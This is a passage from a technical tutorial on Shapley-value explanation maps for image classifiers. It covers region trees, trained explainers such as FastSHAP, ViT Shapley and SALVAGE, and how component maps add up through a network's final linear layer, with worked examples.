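The results were similar across seven experiments, which included two vision transformers, an object detector and a system that finds defects in hazelnuts. On average, ShapBPT with 100 evaluations beat most of the competing methods. However, a method that follows visible edges scores higher on the outline measures even if the network relied only on the dog's face. In a separate test, the team replaced the network with a formula that returns the visible share of the object's pixels, so the correct map is the object's outline. The colour tree beat the rectangles at every number of evaluations. This is good evidence that the colour tree finds objects faster, but it doesn't show how accurate the maps are for a real network with strong interactions.

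Twenty graduate students also ranked maps from four methods by how well they helped to explain the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME, which fits a linear model to fixed segments | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

Each student ranked maps for four images, giving 80 rankings. ShapBPT clearly beat the rectangles, but its leads over GradCAM and LIME were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The students said they preferred ShapBPT's crisp outlines. This preference is useful to know when presenting a map, but people can prefer a map that is wrong about the network.

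### Do the Shapley axioms suit images?

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, give a more principled reason to use regions. They argue that two of the four Shapley axioms fit images poorly. One is symmetry, which applies only to pixels that make the same marginal contributions. Position matters in a convolutional network, so even pixels that look alike rarely meet that condition. But this makes the axiom mostly irrelevant rather than harmful, because it never requires equal attributions for pixels that merely look alike.

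Zhou and colleagues' objection to the null player axiom, which they call the dummy axiom, is more serious. Neighbouring pixels can substitute for one another, so removing any one of them doesn't change the prediction, even though the prediction depends on the group. They conclude that the axiom wrongly gives each of these pixels an attribution of about zero.

This doesn't follow, because the axiom covers only pixels that never change the output, whichever other pixels are visible. If every pixel in a group were like that, revealing them one at a time would never change the output, so the group would have no effect either. But each of the ear's pixels changes the output when it is the hundredth to appear, and their Shapley values add up to the full 4. The Owen value also gives zero to a pixel that never changes the output, because it averages some of the same marginal contributions.

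Zhou and colleagues replace the two axioms with group versions and state that only the Owen value satisfies the new set. But the Owen value violates their group dummy axiom as written, which gives zero to every pixel in a group that has no effect as a whole. Suppose a group has two pixels, one that always raises the logit by 1 and one that always lowers it by 1. The group has no effect, but the Owen values are 1 and −1. The new set also doesn't single out one attribution method. If every pixel is its own group, revealing the pixels in one fixed order satisfies all four axioms.

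The practical part of the proposal doesn't depend on these axioms. O-Shap finds large regions by detecting edges, then builds finer regions that fit inside them. Zhou and colleagues report more precise maps and shorter running times than seven other versions of SHAP. They put the amount of computation between the square and the cube of the number of pixels, which agrees with the formula for binary trees. The good reasons to use a region tree are that it takes less computation and produces a map that is easier to read.

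### Training a network to predict the map

Sampling and region trees repeat their computation for every image. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, spreads the work over a whole collection of images by training an explainer. Covert and colleagues adapted it to vision transformers as ViT Shapley, whose explainer is itself a vision transformer and outputs one attribution for each patch and class.

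It would be natural to train the explainer on exact Shapley values, but these are too expensive to compute. FastSHAP avoids the need for them by using the KernelSHAP regression as its training loss:

L = E[( v(S) − v(no players) − Σ φ(i) )²], where the expectation is over images, classes and coalitions S, and the sum is over every player i in S.

Here φ(i) is the explainer's attribution for patch i, and training samples coalitions in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights. As in KernelSHAP, the loss for each image is lowest at the exact Shapley values, provided the attributions have the correct total. KernelSHAP solves this problem separately for every image, while the explainer is trained on many images and can then be applied to new ones.

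To make the attributions add up, FastSHAP corrects the explainer's raw outputs r(i):

φ(i) = r(i) + ( v(all players) − v(no players) − Σ r(k) ) / d, with the sum over all d players k.

If 196 raw attributions add up to 0.704 and the correct total is 0.9, every patch gets an extra 0.001. This restores efficiency but not the other axioms. A patch in a margin that the network crops off can still get a small attribution, either from the correction or from the explainer's error on that patch.

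Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the average error. If L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would achieve, then

average distance from the Shapley values ≤ √( 2 × H × (L − L*) ),

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1). The distance is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all patches. The proof uses the fact that the loss for one image is a bowl-shaped function of the attributions, with the Shapley values at the bottom. The bowl curves upwards by at least a known amount in every direction, so a loss close to the minimum means that the attributions are close to the Shapley values.

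With 196 patches, H is about 5.85. If the loss is 0.0001 above the minimum, the average distance is at most 0.034, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 0.0024 per patch. For comparison, if revealing the whole image raises a probability by 0.9, the average attribution per patch is about 0.0046.

Computing this bound requires knowing L*, which isn't zero because even exact Shapley values don't fit the coalitions perfectly, as the misses in the three-pixel example show. The bound also covers only the average over images, so a few maps could be much worse. In practice, it justifies choosing between explainers by their loss on held-out images.

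### Cost and results of ViT Shapley

Covert and colleagues took the surrogate network they had fine-tuned on masked images, replaced its output layers and trained it for 100 passes through the data. For each image in a batch, they used 32 coalitions in complementary pairs. Training on two graphics cards took 19 hours for ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) and 60 hours for the larger X-ray set. The trained network then took about 10 milliseconds per image to produce maps for all classes. RISE, which scores patches by averaging the output over 2,000 random masks, took about 8 seconds.

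The researchers compared ViT Shapley with other methods using two metrics, insertion and deletion. For each, they averaged the probability of the correct class as they added patches (insertion) or removed them (deletion), starting with the highest-ranked.

| Data set | Deletion (lower is better): ViT Shapley | Deletion: best other method | Insertion (higher is better): ViT Shapley | Insertion: best other method |
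|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| X-rays | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.945 | 0.946 |

ViT Shapley clearly did best on deletion, but the methods differed little on insertion. It also did well at explaining classes other than the correct one, where several gradient-based methods did worse than random rankings.

The explainer's errors still affect its maps. On 100 ImageNette photographs, KernelSHAP run to convergence had a deletion score of 0.59. The explainer's correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values, given earlier, is for the correct class only, and the average for other classes was nearly 0.7. That is accurate enough to find the main regions but not to compare two patches with similar attributions.

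These tests removed patches using the surrogate, the same network the explainer learned to explain. Fan, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, object that such a map describes the surrogate and not the original network. They tested maps for standard networks on all of ImageNet by measuring the average drop in confidence after altering the highest-ranked pixels. ViT Shapley scored 0.676, behind 0.755 for TokenTM, which tracks how each layer transforms the patches. FastSHAP scored 0.683 on ResNet-50, behind 0.706 for a gradient-based method. So ViT Shapley's lead in its own tests doesn't hold for every network and every way of removing pixels.

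However, the objection applies more to the choice of value function than to trained explainers. The same loss can train an explainer for the original network with a grey baseline. Covert and colleagues also got similar results with an explainer for a classifier that was trained on masked images from the start and so needed no surrogate.

If the network is very large, evaluating it repeatedly throughout training can be too slow. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Seq2SHAP, an explainer for models that answer questions about images. Seq2SHAP learns from stored KernelSHAP estimates, so the large model evaluates each training example's coalitions only once. The estimates are noisy, but the noise partly averages out over many examples. Seq2SHAP produces an explanation in 0.13 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 evaluations.

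The correlation of about 0.99 between the two methods' results is for a single score that measures how much the answer relies on the text, so it doesn't show that the maps agree patch by patch. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also didn't test linearity, which would have required training separate explainers and combining their outputs.

### SALVAGE's loss and sampling

The squared-error loss puts no limit on sums of probabilities, so a prediction can exceed 1. Suppose the dog probability is 0.1 for the masked image and 0.6 when only one of three patches is visible, whichever one it is. Adding the three gains of 0.5 to 0.1 predicts a probability of 1.6 when all three are visible. *SALVAGE* (Naouar, Raum and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding the scores and then turning the sum into probabilities.

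Their explainer outputs two scores for each patch and class, φ⁺(i) for when the patch is visible and φ⁻(i) for when it is hidden. For a coalition S, the predicted class probabilities are

u(S) = softmax( Σ φ⁺(i) over visible patches + Σ φ⁻(i) over hidden patches ).

Two-class problems use a sigmoid instead of the softmax. Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between u(S) and the classifier's actual probabilities. A patch's attribution is φ⁺(i) − φ⁻(i), the change in the summed score when the patch goes from hidden to visible.

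SALVAGE also changes which coalitions the explainer is trained on. With random masks, the predicted class's probability is often high in nearly all the masked images or low in nearly all of them. To get a more even mix, SALVAGE picks the number of patches at random and then favours those with high current attributions. If three patches have attributions of 0, 1 and 3, their chances of being picked first are 0, 25% and 75%. Half of the masks keep the picked patches visible and the other half hide them.

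Naouar and colleagues compared maps by the difference between the insertion and deletion scores, in percentage points.

| Data set | RISE | ViT Shapley | SALVAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 22.9 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| X-rays | 56.5 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 63.7 | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| White blood cells | 20.7 | 57.4 | 69.7 |

In separate tests of the two changes, the new loss improved results on three data sets and made them slightly worse on the X-rays. The new sampling clearly improved results on ImageNette and the X-rays, but only a little on the other two data sets.

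These scores show that SALVAGE ranks patches well, but not that its attributions are closer to Shapley values. The proof behind FastSHAP depends on squared error, the KernelSHAP weights and the efficiency constraint, and SALVAGE changes all three. SALVAGE passes its scores through a softmax, so its attributions are on the scale of logits, while ViT Shapley's are on the scale of probabilities. SALVAGE seems the better choice for ranking patches, but the FastSHAP loss is safer for estimates of Shapley values with a known target.

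### Networks that explain their own predictions

With every patch visible, SALVAGE's explainer predicts both the class and the map. As a classifier, it was right on 98.9% of ImageNette test images, compared with 99.7% for the network it was trained to explain. On the cat and dog breeds, it was right on 93.3%, compared with 95.9% for the network. If a small loss of accuracy is acceptable, the explainer can replace the classifier, and the map then adds up to the score that determines the prediction.

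Fan and colleagues build this into the network from the beginning. Their network outputs a score for every patch and class, and the logit of a class is the sum of its patch scores. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a multiple of a Shapley loss,

( v(S) − Σ φ(i) )², with the sum over every patch i in S,

where φ(i) is the patch's score in the full image and v(S) is the same network's logit when only the patches in S are present. The empty coalition has a value of 0, so efficiency holds automatically. There is no separate surrogate or explainer.

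When training started from pretrained weights, the method reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, compared with 75.0% for the standard version. With ResNet-50 it reached 76.3%, compared with 75.3%, but a prediction took about 60% more computation. The extra training may account for some of the gain. HarsanyiNet, whose Shapley values are exact, reached 67.1% in the same comparison.

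On the test of altering the highest-ranked pixels, the new networks scored 0.803 and 0.806, slightly above HarsanyiNet's 0.798. But these scores come from different networks, and a network that loses confidence more easily will score higher with equally good maps. The Shapley loss also changes the network, since the loss falls if patches interact less. That may make the network easier to understand, but its maps don't explain the original network's predictions. The maps are also only approximate Shapley values, unlike HarsanyiNet's, because training never fully minimizes the loss.

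### One image, many images or a changing model

Training an explainer makes no sense for a single image. A region tree with a budget of 100 to 1,000 evaluations gives a readable map in about a second, and a second run with a different tree shows how much the map depends on the grouping of pixels. If the attributions need to be Shapley values, a sampling method with a few dozen segments is the better choice.

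The number of images needed before a trained explainer saves time depends on the accuracy required. At the speed of Covert and colleagues' runs, paired KernelSHAP takes about four minutes per image to make the 40,000 evaluations it needs to match ViT Shapley on ImageNette, so it could explain about 285 images in the 19 hours it took to train ViT Shapley. A faster estimator would raise that number, as would counting the surrogate's training time. The explainer is much faster for thousands of similar images, or when maps have to appear instantly. Running a slower method on a random sample is still worthwhile, especially if new images come from a different camera or hospital.

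Region trees suit a network that is updated often. Each update changes the game, and an explainer trained before the update may keep producing plausible maps of the old version. Retraining from the previous explainer would probably take less time than starting over, but it has to be done after every update that matters. ShapBPT's tree depends only on the image, so the same tree can be used for every version of the network. If the splits are also the same, any difference between two maps comes from the network and not from the grouping. A self-explaining network also keeps its maps up to date, as long as every round of training includes the Shapley loss.

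## Summing component maps through the final linear layer

Each method so far produces a map for one chosen output. If that output is a logit, the network computes it in the last step as a weighted sum of components. Summing the component maps with the same weights gives a map of the logit.

### The derivation

Let h(k, S) be the value of component k when only coalition S is visible. The logit of class c on the same masked image is

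v(c, S) = b(c) + Σ w(c,k) × h(k, S), summed over all components k.

The weights and the constant don't depend on S, because masking changes the image and leaves the network's parameters alone. When player i joins S, the logit changes by

v(c, S ∪ {i}) − v(c, S) = b(c) − b(c) + Σ w(c,k) × ( h(k, S ∪ {i}) − h(k, S) ).

The constant cancels, and each remaining bracket is player i's marginal contribution to one component. To get the Shapley value, multiply by the coalition's weight, q(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!, and add over every coalition S without i:

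φ(i, c) = Σ q(S) × Σ w(c,k) × ( h(k, S ∪ {i}) − h(k, S) ), with the first sum over S and the second over k.

Since q(S) is the same for every component and w(c,k) is the same for every coalition, the two sums can trade places. The sum over coalitions is then the Shapley value of player i for component k, which leaves

φ(i, c) = Σ w(c,k) × φ(i, k), summed over all components k.

Nothing here restricts the layers before the final one. The components can be any function of the pixels, with any interactions.

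The constant b(c) is still part of the fully masked image's score, and a Shapley map always leaves that score out. Adding 10 to b(c) would raise the "dog" logit by 10 on every masked image without changing the map.

The derivation requires h(k, S) to come from the same masked image for every component, so all the component maps must have the same players, baseline and removal rule. Checking that the attributions have the right total won't always catch a mismatch. For example, the edge detector from earlier gives all the credit to the left pixel with a black baseline and to the right pixel with a white one. If a logit is the sum of two copies of it, the correct map is (6, 0) with black or (0, 6) with white. If one component map uses black and the other uses white, they add up to (3, 3), which also has a total of 6.

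Summing can also give a wrong map when the component maps use different players. Suppose two identical components each rise by 1 only when three pixels are all visible, and the logit is the first minus the second, so it is always zero and its map should be blank. If the first map treats the three pixels separately and the second merges pixels 1 and 2 into a patch, the summed map gives the patch 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 and pixel 3 gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

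Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, prove that the only method that satisfies the four Shapley axioms is to compute the Shapley values of each output separately. A method that explained all the components jointly and moved some credit from a fur component to an ear component, for example, would violate at least one axiom. They treat the outputs as a single game in which each coalition's value is a list of numbers, and they apply the axioms to the whole list. In one such game, the first number is 1 when every member of some set T is visible and 0 otherwise, and all the other numbers are always 0. Players outside T get a list of zeros. Players in T must get identical lists that add up to the total, so their lists have zeros everywhere except in first place. No credit moves between outputs in this game, and linearity extends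 the result to every game.

### The three pixels again

The logit in the three-pixel example has so far been a table of eight numbers. Suppose it comes from two components. The first, h(1), is 1 if pixels 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise. The second, h(2), is 1 if at least one of pixels 2 and 3 is visible and 0 otherwise. The final layer computes the logit as 2 × h(1) − h(2) + 0.5.

| Visible pixels | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
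|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h(2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The bottom row matches the original table. The component maps are easy to calculate. h(1) rises to 1 when the later of pixels 1 and 2 appears, and each of them is the later one in half the orders, so its map is (½, ½, 0). h(2) rises to 1 when the earlier of pixels 2 and 3 appears, and each of them is the earlier one in half the orders, so its map is (0, ½, ½). Multiplying the maps by their weights, 2 and −1, gives the contributions to the logit.

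| Pixel | Through h(1) | Through h(2) | Summed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 1 |

These are the Shapley values found earlier from the six orders. The table also shows why pixel 2's attribution is only 0.5. The pixel contributes 1 through the first component and −0.5 through the second.

### Pooling, normalisation, new classes and ensembles

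The same rule covers any other step that only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, sums them, and adds a constant. One such step is average pooling, which many convolutional networks use to produce their components. Each component is the mean of one feature over a grid of positions, so its map is the mean of the maps for those positions. For the common 7×7 grid, that is 49 maps. Ancona and colleagues therefore count average pooling as a linear layer.

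Unlike average pooling, max pooling breaks linearity, as *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) points out. Suppose one position has the value 1 when pixel 1 is visible and another has the value 3 when pixel 2 is visible. Their maps are (1, 0) and (0, 3). Average pooling gives the mean of the two maps, (0.5, 1.5), while max pooling gives (0.5, 2.5). Weights chosen to reproduce the max-pooling result from the two maps would fail on another image. Component maps still add up in a network with max pooling just before the final layer, as long as the components are the values after pooling.

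Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each feature, divides by a standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result. When a trained network makes predictions, the mean and standard deviation are fixed numbers saved from training, so the whole step has the form

new value = s × old value + t,

with constants s and t. The map of the new value is s times the map of the old one, and t cancels just as b(c) does. During training, however, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. If someone forgets to switch the network out of training mode, the output for one masked image depends on which other masked images share its batch, and v(S) no longer has a definite value. Layer normalisation, common in vision transformers, calculates its mean and standard deviation afresh for every image, so it isn't linear. If it comes right before the final layer, the components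 have to be the values after it.

The map for the difference between two logits uses the differences between the two classes' weights. Suppose the logit in the three-pixel example is for "dog" and the "cat" logit is h(1) + h(2). The cat map is then (½, 1, ½). The dog logit minus the cat logit has weights 1 and −2, so its map is (½, −½, −1), which equals the dog map minus the cat map.

Someone could even add the class "cat" later by training new final-layer weights on the same components. If the component maps are saved, the map for "cat" requires no new evaluations. This works only if the earlier layers stay fixed, because changing them would make the components different functions of the image and their saved maps out of date.

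If an ensemble averages the logits of five networks, its map is the average of the five networks' maps. The networks can have different designs, but each must receive the same masked images. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, its map is the average of the five probability maps. If it takes a majority vote, its map can't be found by averaging the networks' maps.

### A network that compares images with prototypes

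*Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest published example of a summed map. The example uses ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by its resemblance to prototypes, which are feature vectors taken from training images. For each prototype, the network finds the most similar position in its feature grid and records the distance. A final linear layer turns the distances into logits, so the distances are the components. A smaller distance to a dog prototype raises the dog logit, so the layer gives that distance a negative weight. A pixel that brings the image closer to the prototype is therefore negative on the distance map and positive on the map for the dog logit.

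ProtoPNet's original explanations enlarge the grid of distances to the size of the image. Wolf and colleagues give the example of a tiny network in which only the top-left pixel activates the bottom-right position of the grid, so the enlarged map highlights the wrong corner. They instead compute a Shapley map for each distance. They tested these maps on eight models by deleting the highest-ranked pixels of the image that each prototype came from. This affected the distance more than a thousand times as much as deleting pixels ranked by the original maps. Wolf and colleagues state that the weighted sum of the distance maps explains the prediction, but they tested only maps of single prototypes.

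ProtoPNet normally applies a logarithmic function to each distance before the final layer. Wolf and colleagues removed this step to make the logits linear in the distances. They could instead have kept the function and mapped its outputs, since the final layer adds those up.

They estimated the Shapley values with DASP, Ancona and colleagues' polynomial-time algorithm. DASP treats the visible pixels as a random coalition of a given size and passes a mean and a variance through the network, layer by layer. At a linear layer, the output mean is the weighted sum of the input means, plus the bias. DASP's component maps therefore add up exactly to its map for the logit, even though each is an approximation. At this resolution, with 32 evaluations per input value, DASP took about 90 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card.

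For networks in which each prototype affects only one class, Wolf and colleagues suggest saving time by computing the class maps and using linearity to derive the prototype maps from them. If each class has a single prototype, dividing the class map by the prototype's weight gives the prototype map. With five prototypes per class, the class map determines only the weighted sum of their maps. More classes help when they use the same components. In the three-pixel example, adding the dog and cat maps gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which is three times the map of h(1). But a network with 2,048 components and 1,000 classes has too few class maps to recover every component map.

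### One set of masked images for all components

When there are too many coalitions to list, the component maps are estimates. They should all come from the same sample:

1. Fix the players, baseline and removal rule, and switch the network out of training mode.
2. Draw the coalitions, or the orders, once.
3. Run the network once on each masked image and store every component.
4. Apply the same estimator to the stored values of each component.
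5. Multiply each component map by its weight for the class and add them up.

For 196 patches and 100 orders, step 3 produces 19,502 lists of components. Storing them all takes about 160 megabytes, with 2,048 components per list and four bytes per number. Permutation sampling needs far less memory because it can keep only a running total for each patch and component, which is about 400,000 numbers.

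Rounding the stored values to save space has little effect on the attributions. Biccari and colleagues prove that if two games differ by at most some amount on every coalition, no attribution differs by more than twice that amount. If rounding never changes the logit by more than 0.01, no attribution changes by more than 0.02.

Some software reruns the network for each output it explains. With 2,048 components, that would increase the number of evaluations from 19,502 to about 40 million, and the running time from 20 seconds to 11 hours at 1,000 evaluations per second.

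### Why the estimates add up exactly

The estimates for a logit and for its components contain random errors, yet with shared coalitions they satisfy the same equation as the exact values. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, show that the common sampling methods all do the same kind of calculation, multiplying the sampled outputs by coefficients and adding the results:

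estimate(i) = Σ a(i, S) × v(S), summed over the sampled coalitions, including the empty and full ones.

The coefficients a(i, S) depend on which coalitions are in the sample and not on what the network outputs for them. Putting the formula for the logit in place of v(S) gives

estimate(i, c) = b(c) × Σ a(i, S) + Σ w(c,k) × estimate(i, k).

The last term is the summed map. The first term vanishes if the coefficients for each player add up to zero, meaning that the estimator assigns every player zero when the output is constant. Permutation sampling meets this condition because every marginal contribution adds one output and subtracts another. KernelSHAP meets it by subtracting v(no players) from every output before fitting. MSR, which reuses every evaluation for every player, can fail on raw outputs because a random sample rarely balances the coalitions with and without a given player. Subtracting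 each component's fully masked value before running MSR fixes this.

That KernelSHAP has this form is less obvious, since it solves a regression. Let X be a table with one row per sampled coalition, containing 1 for each visible player and 0 for each hidden one. Let W hold the weights of the coalitions and y the outputs minus v(no players). Without the efficiency constraint, the solution is

β = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀW y.

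Everything to the left of y depends only on the coalitions. The efficiency constraint adds a correction that is linear in y and in the total to be distributed, so the whole estimate is linear in the outputs.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) compares the usual estimator with a variant that is easier to analyse and provably unbiased. The usual estimator had much lower variance. With either one, the component maps add up exactly if they all use the same coalitions.

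The weighted sum of the component maps equals the logit's map even when the estimates are very poor, as long as they all use the same orders. If permutation sampling uses only the order 2, 1, 3, its map is (1, 0, 0) for h(1) and (0, 1, 0) for h(2). The weighted sum is (2, −1, 0), which matches the logit's map for that order. If h(2) instead uses the order 3, 1, 2, its map becomes (0, 0, 1) and the sum becomes (2, 0, −1). This matches neither of the logit's own maps, which are (2, −1, 0) for the first order and (0, 2, −1) for the second.

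Comparing the summed map with a map of the logit estimated directly from the stored logits is a useful test of the code. Any difference larger than rounding error means that a weight is wrong, the components come from the wrong layer, or the coalitions don't match. A perfect match is no evidence that either map is accurate.

### Estimators that break the sum

Additivity fails when an estimator's coefficients depend on the outputs, because each component then gets its own coefficients. This happens with lasso regression, which some versions of KernelSHAP use. Lasso adds a penalty on the size of the attributions, and Ancona and colleagues note that this biases the result. In the simplest case, the penalty moves every attribution towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.3, and sets any smaller attribution to zero. Suppose a pixel's attribution without the penalty would be 0.2 for each of two components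 with weights of 1. With the penalty, both component maps give it zero, and so does their sum, but the logit's own map gives it 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Kelodjou and colleagues describe a related option that limits how many players get a nonzero attribution. If each component keeps a different set of players, the component maps again don't add up to the logit's map.

Decision trees fitted separately to each component can also differ in structure. Take a logit of 2 × h(1) + h(2), where this time h(1) is 1 when pixel 1 is visible and h(2) is 1 when pixel 2 is visible. A tree with a single split can match either component perfectly, and the summed map is (2, 1). A single-split tree fitted to the logit can use only one pixel, so it splits on pixel 1 and gives (2, 0). Here the summed map is correct, so a sum that disagrees with the direct estimate is not necessarily worse. But when the two disagree, the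 component maps no longer explain the map computed for the class.

Region trees behave similarly when each component splits its own regions. In the original three-pixel logit, if pixels 1 and 2 share a region and the budget runs out before it splits, the direct map is (0.75, 0.75, −0.5). The unsplit region gives (½, ½, 0) for h(1) and (¼, ¼, ½) for h(2), so the weighted sum agrees with the direct map. But if the algorithm splits the region for h(2) and not for h(1), the map of h(2) becomes (0, ½, ½) and the weighted sum becomes (1, 0.5, −0.5).

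Trained explainers are the hardest to make additive. Perfect explainers would output the true Shapley values, so their component maps would add up, but real explainers have errors, which differ between explainers trained separately. Zhang and colleagues' explainer, SimSHAP, is trained on noisy estimates of the Shapley values instead of using the KernelSHAP loss. If the components share coalitions, these estimates add up exactly, but a neural network trained on the sum of two sets of estimates doesn't in general output the sum of what networks trained on each set would output.

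Most of these methods add up again if all the components share whatever the estimator would otherwise choose separately.

| Method | What the components must share |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Orders |
| KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, no penalty | Coalitions and their weights |
| PolySHAP and OddSHAP | Coalitions, weights and groups of players |
| KernelSHAP with lasso | Coalitions and selected players, with a final fit that has no penalty |
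| RegressionMSR | Coalitions and the splits of every tree |
| Region trees | Region splits |
| Trained explainers | One explainer that outputs all the component maps, with the class map defined as their weighted sum |

The shared choice can come from the logit of the class that matters most. For instance, an algorithm can use the dog logit to select which regions to split, then use the resulting regions for every component. However, a component with little influence on that logit may get a coarse map.

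### Errors in a summed map

Sharing coalitions also changes the size of the error. For two components with weights w(1) and w(2), standard errors s(1) and s(2), and a correlation of r between their errors, the squared standard error of the sum is

w(1)² × s(1)² + w(2)² × s(2)² + 2 × r × w(1) × w(2) × s(1) × s(2).

Suppose two components have weights 1 and −1, and each attribution has a standard error of 0.1. If both components respond to much the same parts of a dog and are evaluated on the same sampled coalitions, their errors will be similar, so assume a correlation of 0.95. The weighted sum then has a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.019 = 0.001 and a standard error of about 0.03. With separate coalitions, the errors are uncorrelated, so the variance is 0.02 and the standard error is about 0.14. Separate samples would need 20 times as many evaluations per component to reach the same standard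 error as shared ones.

If both weights are 1, the correlation increases the error of the sum. The standard error is about 0.20 with shared coalitions and 0.14 with separate ones, but the separate samples take twice as many evaluations. A larger shared sample that uses the same number of evaluations also has an error of about 0.14. In general, if errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a shared sample is never worse than dividing the same number of evaluations evenly among separate samples, because the squared error of a sum of K terms is at most K times the sum of their squared errors.

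*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) uses correlated errors to correct Shapley value estimates. It also estimates a second quantity whose true value is known, then uses the error in that estimate to correct the Shapley value estimate. The correction requires the variances and covariance of the two estimates. For KernelSHAP, the paper gets about the same values for these from the regression's error formula as from repeatedly refitting the regression to random resamples of the coalitions.

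To estimate the standard error of a summed map, one can resample the stored coalitions, recompute the class map each time and take the standard deviation of the results. This takes little compute because every output is already stored, and it avoids working out the correlations between 2,048 components. With permutation sampling, it is enough to calculate the logit's change for each player in each order and use the ordinary standard error.

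An accurate class map doesn't guarantee accurate component maps. In the example with weights 1 and −1, the class map has an error of 0.03 while the component maps have errors of 0.1. Reducing the component errors to 0.03 takes ten times as many evaluations. Enough evaluations for an accurate class map may therefore be too few to show which component each patch affected the class score through.

### What summing saves

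For a single class, summing component maps saves no network evaluations. Computing the logit's map directly takes the same masked images as computing the component maps, with the logit recorded instead of the components, and summing adds arithmetic. To find only which patches raised the "dog" logit, it is better to explain the logit directly.

Component maps are useful for answering further questions about the same image. They show how each patch affected the score, as they did for pixel 2. They also let us explain a new class or a retrained final layer without running the network again. For the network's existing classes, storing all the logits is enough, since every evaluation already produces them.

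Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use linearity in the opposite direction, to avoid making separate maps. They want one map for a network whose outputs have no labels. Their solution is to weight each component by its own value on the full image and add up the component maps. By linearity, this equals the map of a single function,

g(S) = Σ h(k, full image) × h(k, S), summed over all components k,

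in which the first factor stays fixed as the mask changes. In the three-pixel example, both components equal 1 on the full image, so the map is (½, ½, 0) + (0, ½, ½) = (½, 1, ½). Its total is 2, the sum of the squared components.

With a gradient method, explaining g once takes much less computation than making thousands of component maps, because each output typically needs a separate backward pass. The saving is smaller with Shapley sampling, where one forward run already gives all the components, and is mainly in arithmetic and storage. However, the single map can't show which components were responsible.

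### Is linearity only a convenience?

Summing maps relies on linearity, and some researchers doubt that a good explanation must satisfy it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that the sum of two games has no particular meaning. It quotes a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, which calls the linearity axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and the null player axiom. On this view, the axiom mainly serves to make the Shapley value unique.

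The objection has force when nobody adds games together. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to language models, states that linearity has "no operational role" in its work for this reason. In a final linear layer, however, the network itself multiplies the components by weights and adds them up, so the sum of games describes a step of the computation. Ancona and colleagues justify the axiom in the same way, by the need to preserve linear relationships within a network. Kumar and colleagues concede that linearity seems necessary for attributions to be meaningful in an additive model, because the other axioms would also allow equal shares for all players that aren't null players.

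Uniqueness doesn't depend on assuming linearity, either. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) lists Young's monotonicity condition as an alternative, under which a player's attribution must not fall if none of its marginal contributions does. Equal shares violate this condition. Suppose pixel 1 always adds 1 and pixel 2 always adds 3, so equal shares give each pixel 2. If pixel 2 is changed to add only 1, pixel 1's attribution falls to 1 although its marginal contributions are unchanged. Monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together determine the Shapley value, and linearity then follows from its formula.

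Kumar and colleagues have a second objection that this reply doesn't address. They consider a model that multiplies its inputs together, where each input averages zero and a hidden input is replaced by its average. The product is zero unless every input is visible, so all the inputs get the same attribution, even if one is far larger than the others. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative about such a model as equal shares would be about a linear one. Enouen and Liu (2025) reach a similar conclusion about interactions in general in *INSTASHAP*. They recommend training an additive model on the same data and being wary of Shapley values if that model can't match the network's accuracy. They found a large gap in accuracy on photographs of birds.

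Although the final layer is additive in the components, the components are rarely additive in the pixels. In the three-pixel example, h(1) is a product that equals 1 only when both of its pixels are visible. Its map splits the credit equally between them because Shapley values divide every interaction equally among the pixels involved. Linearity carries these splits through to the class map without adding error, but it doesn't make them more informative.

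Additivity also does not favour Shapley values over other linear methods. Occlusion gives (1, 1, 0) for h(1) and (0, 0, 0) for h(2). Their weighted sum is (2, 2, 0), which matches the logit's occlusion map from earlier, even though that map has the wrong total. *TopoSHAP* (2026) cites all four axioms as the reason that explainable machine learning adopted Shapley values, and the argument for Shapley values does need the three besides linearity. Linearity guarantees that the class map is the weighted sum of the component maps, while efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom determine what those component maps are.

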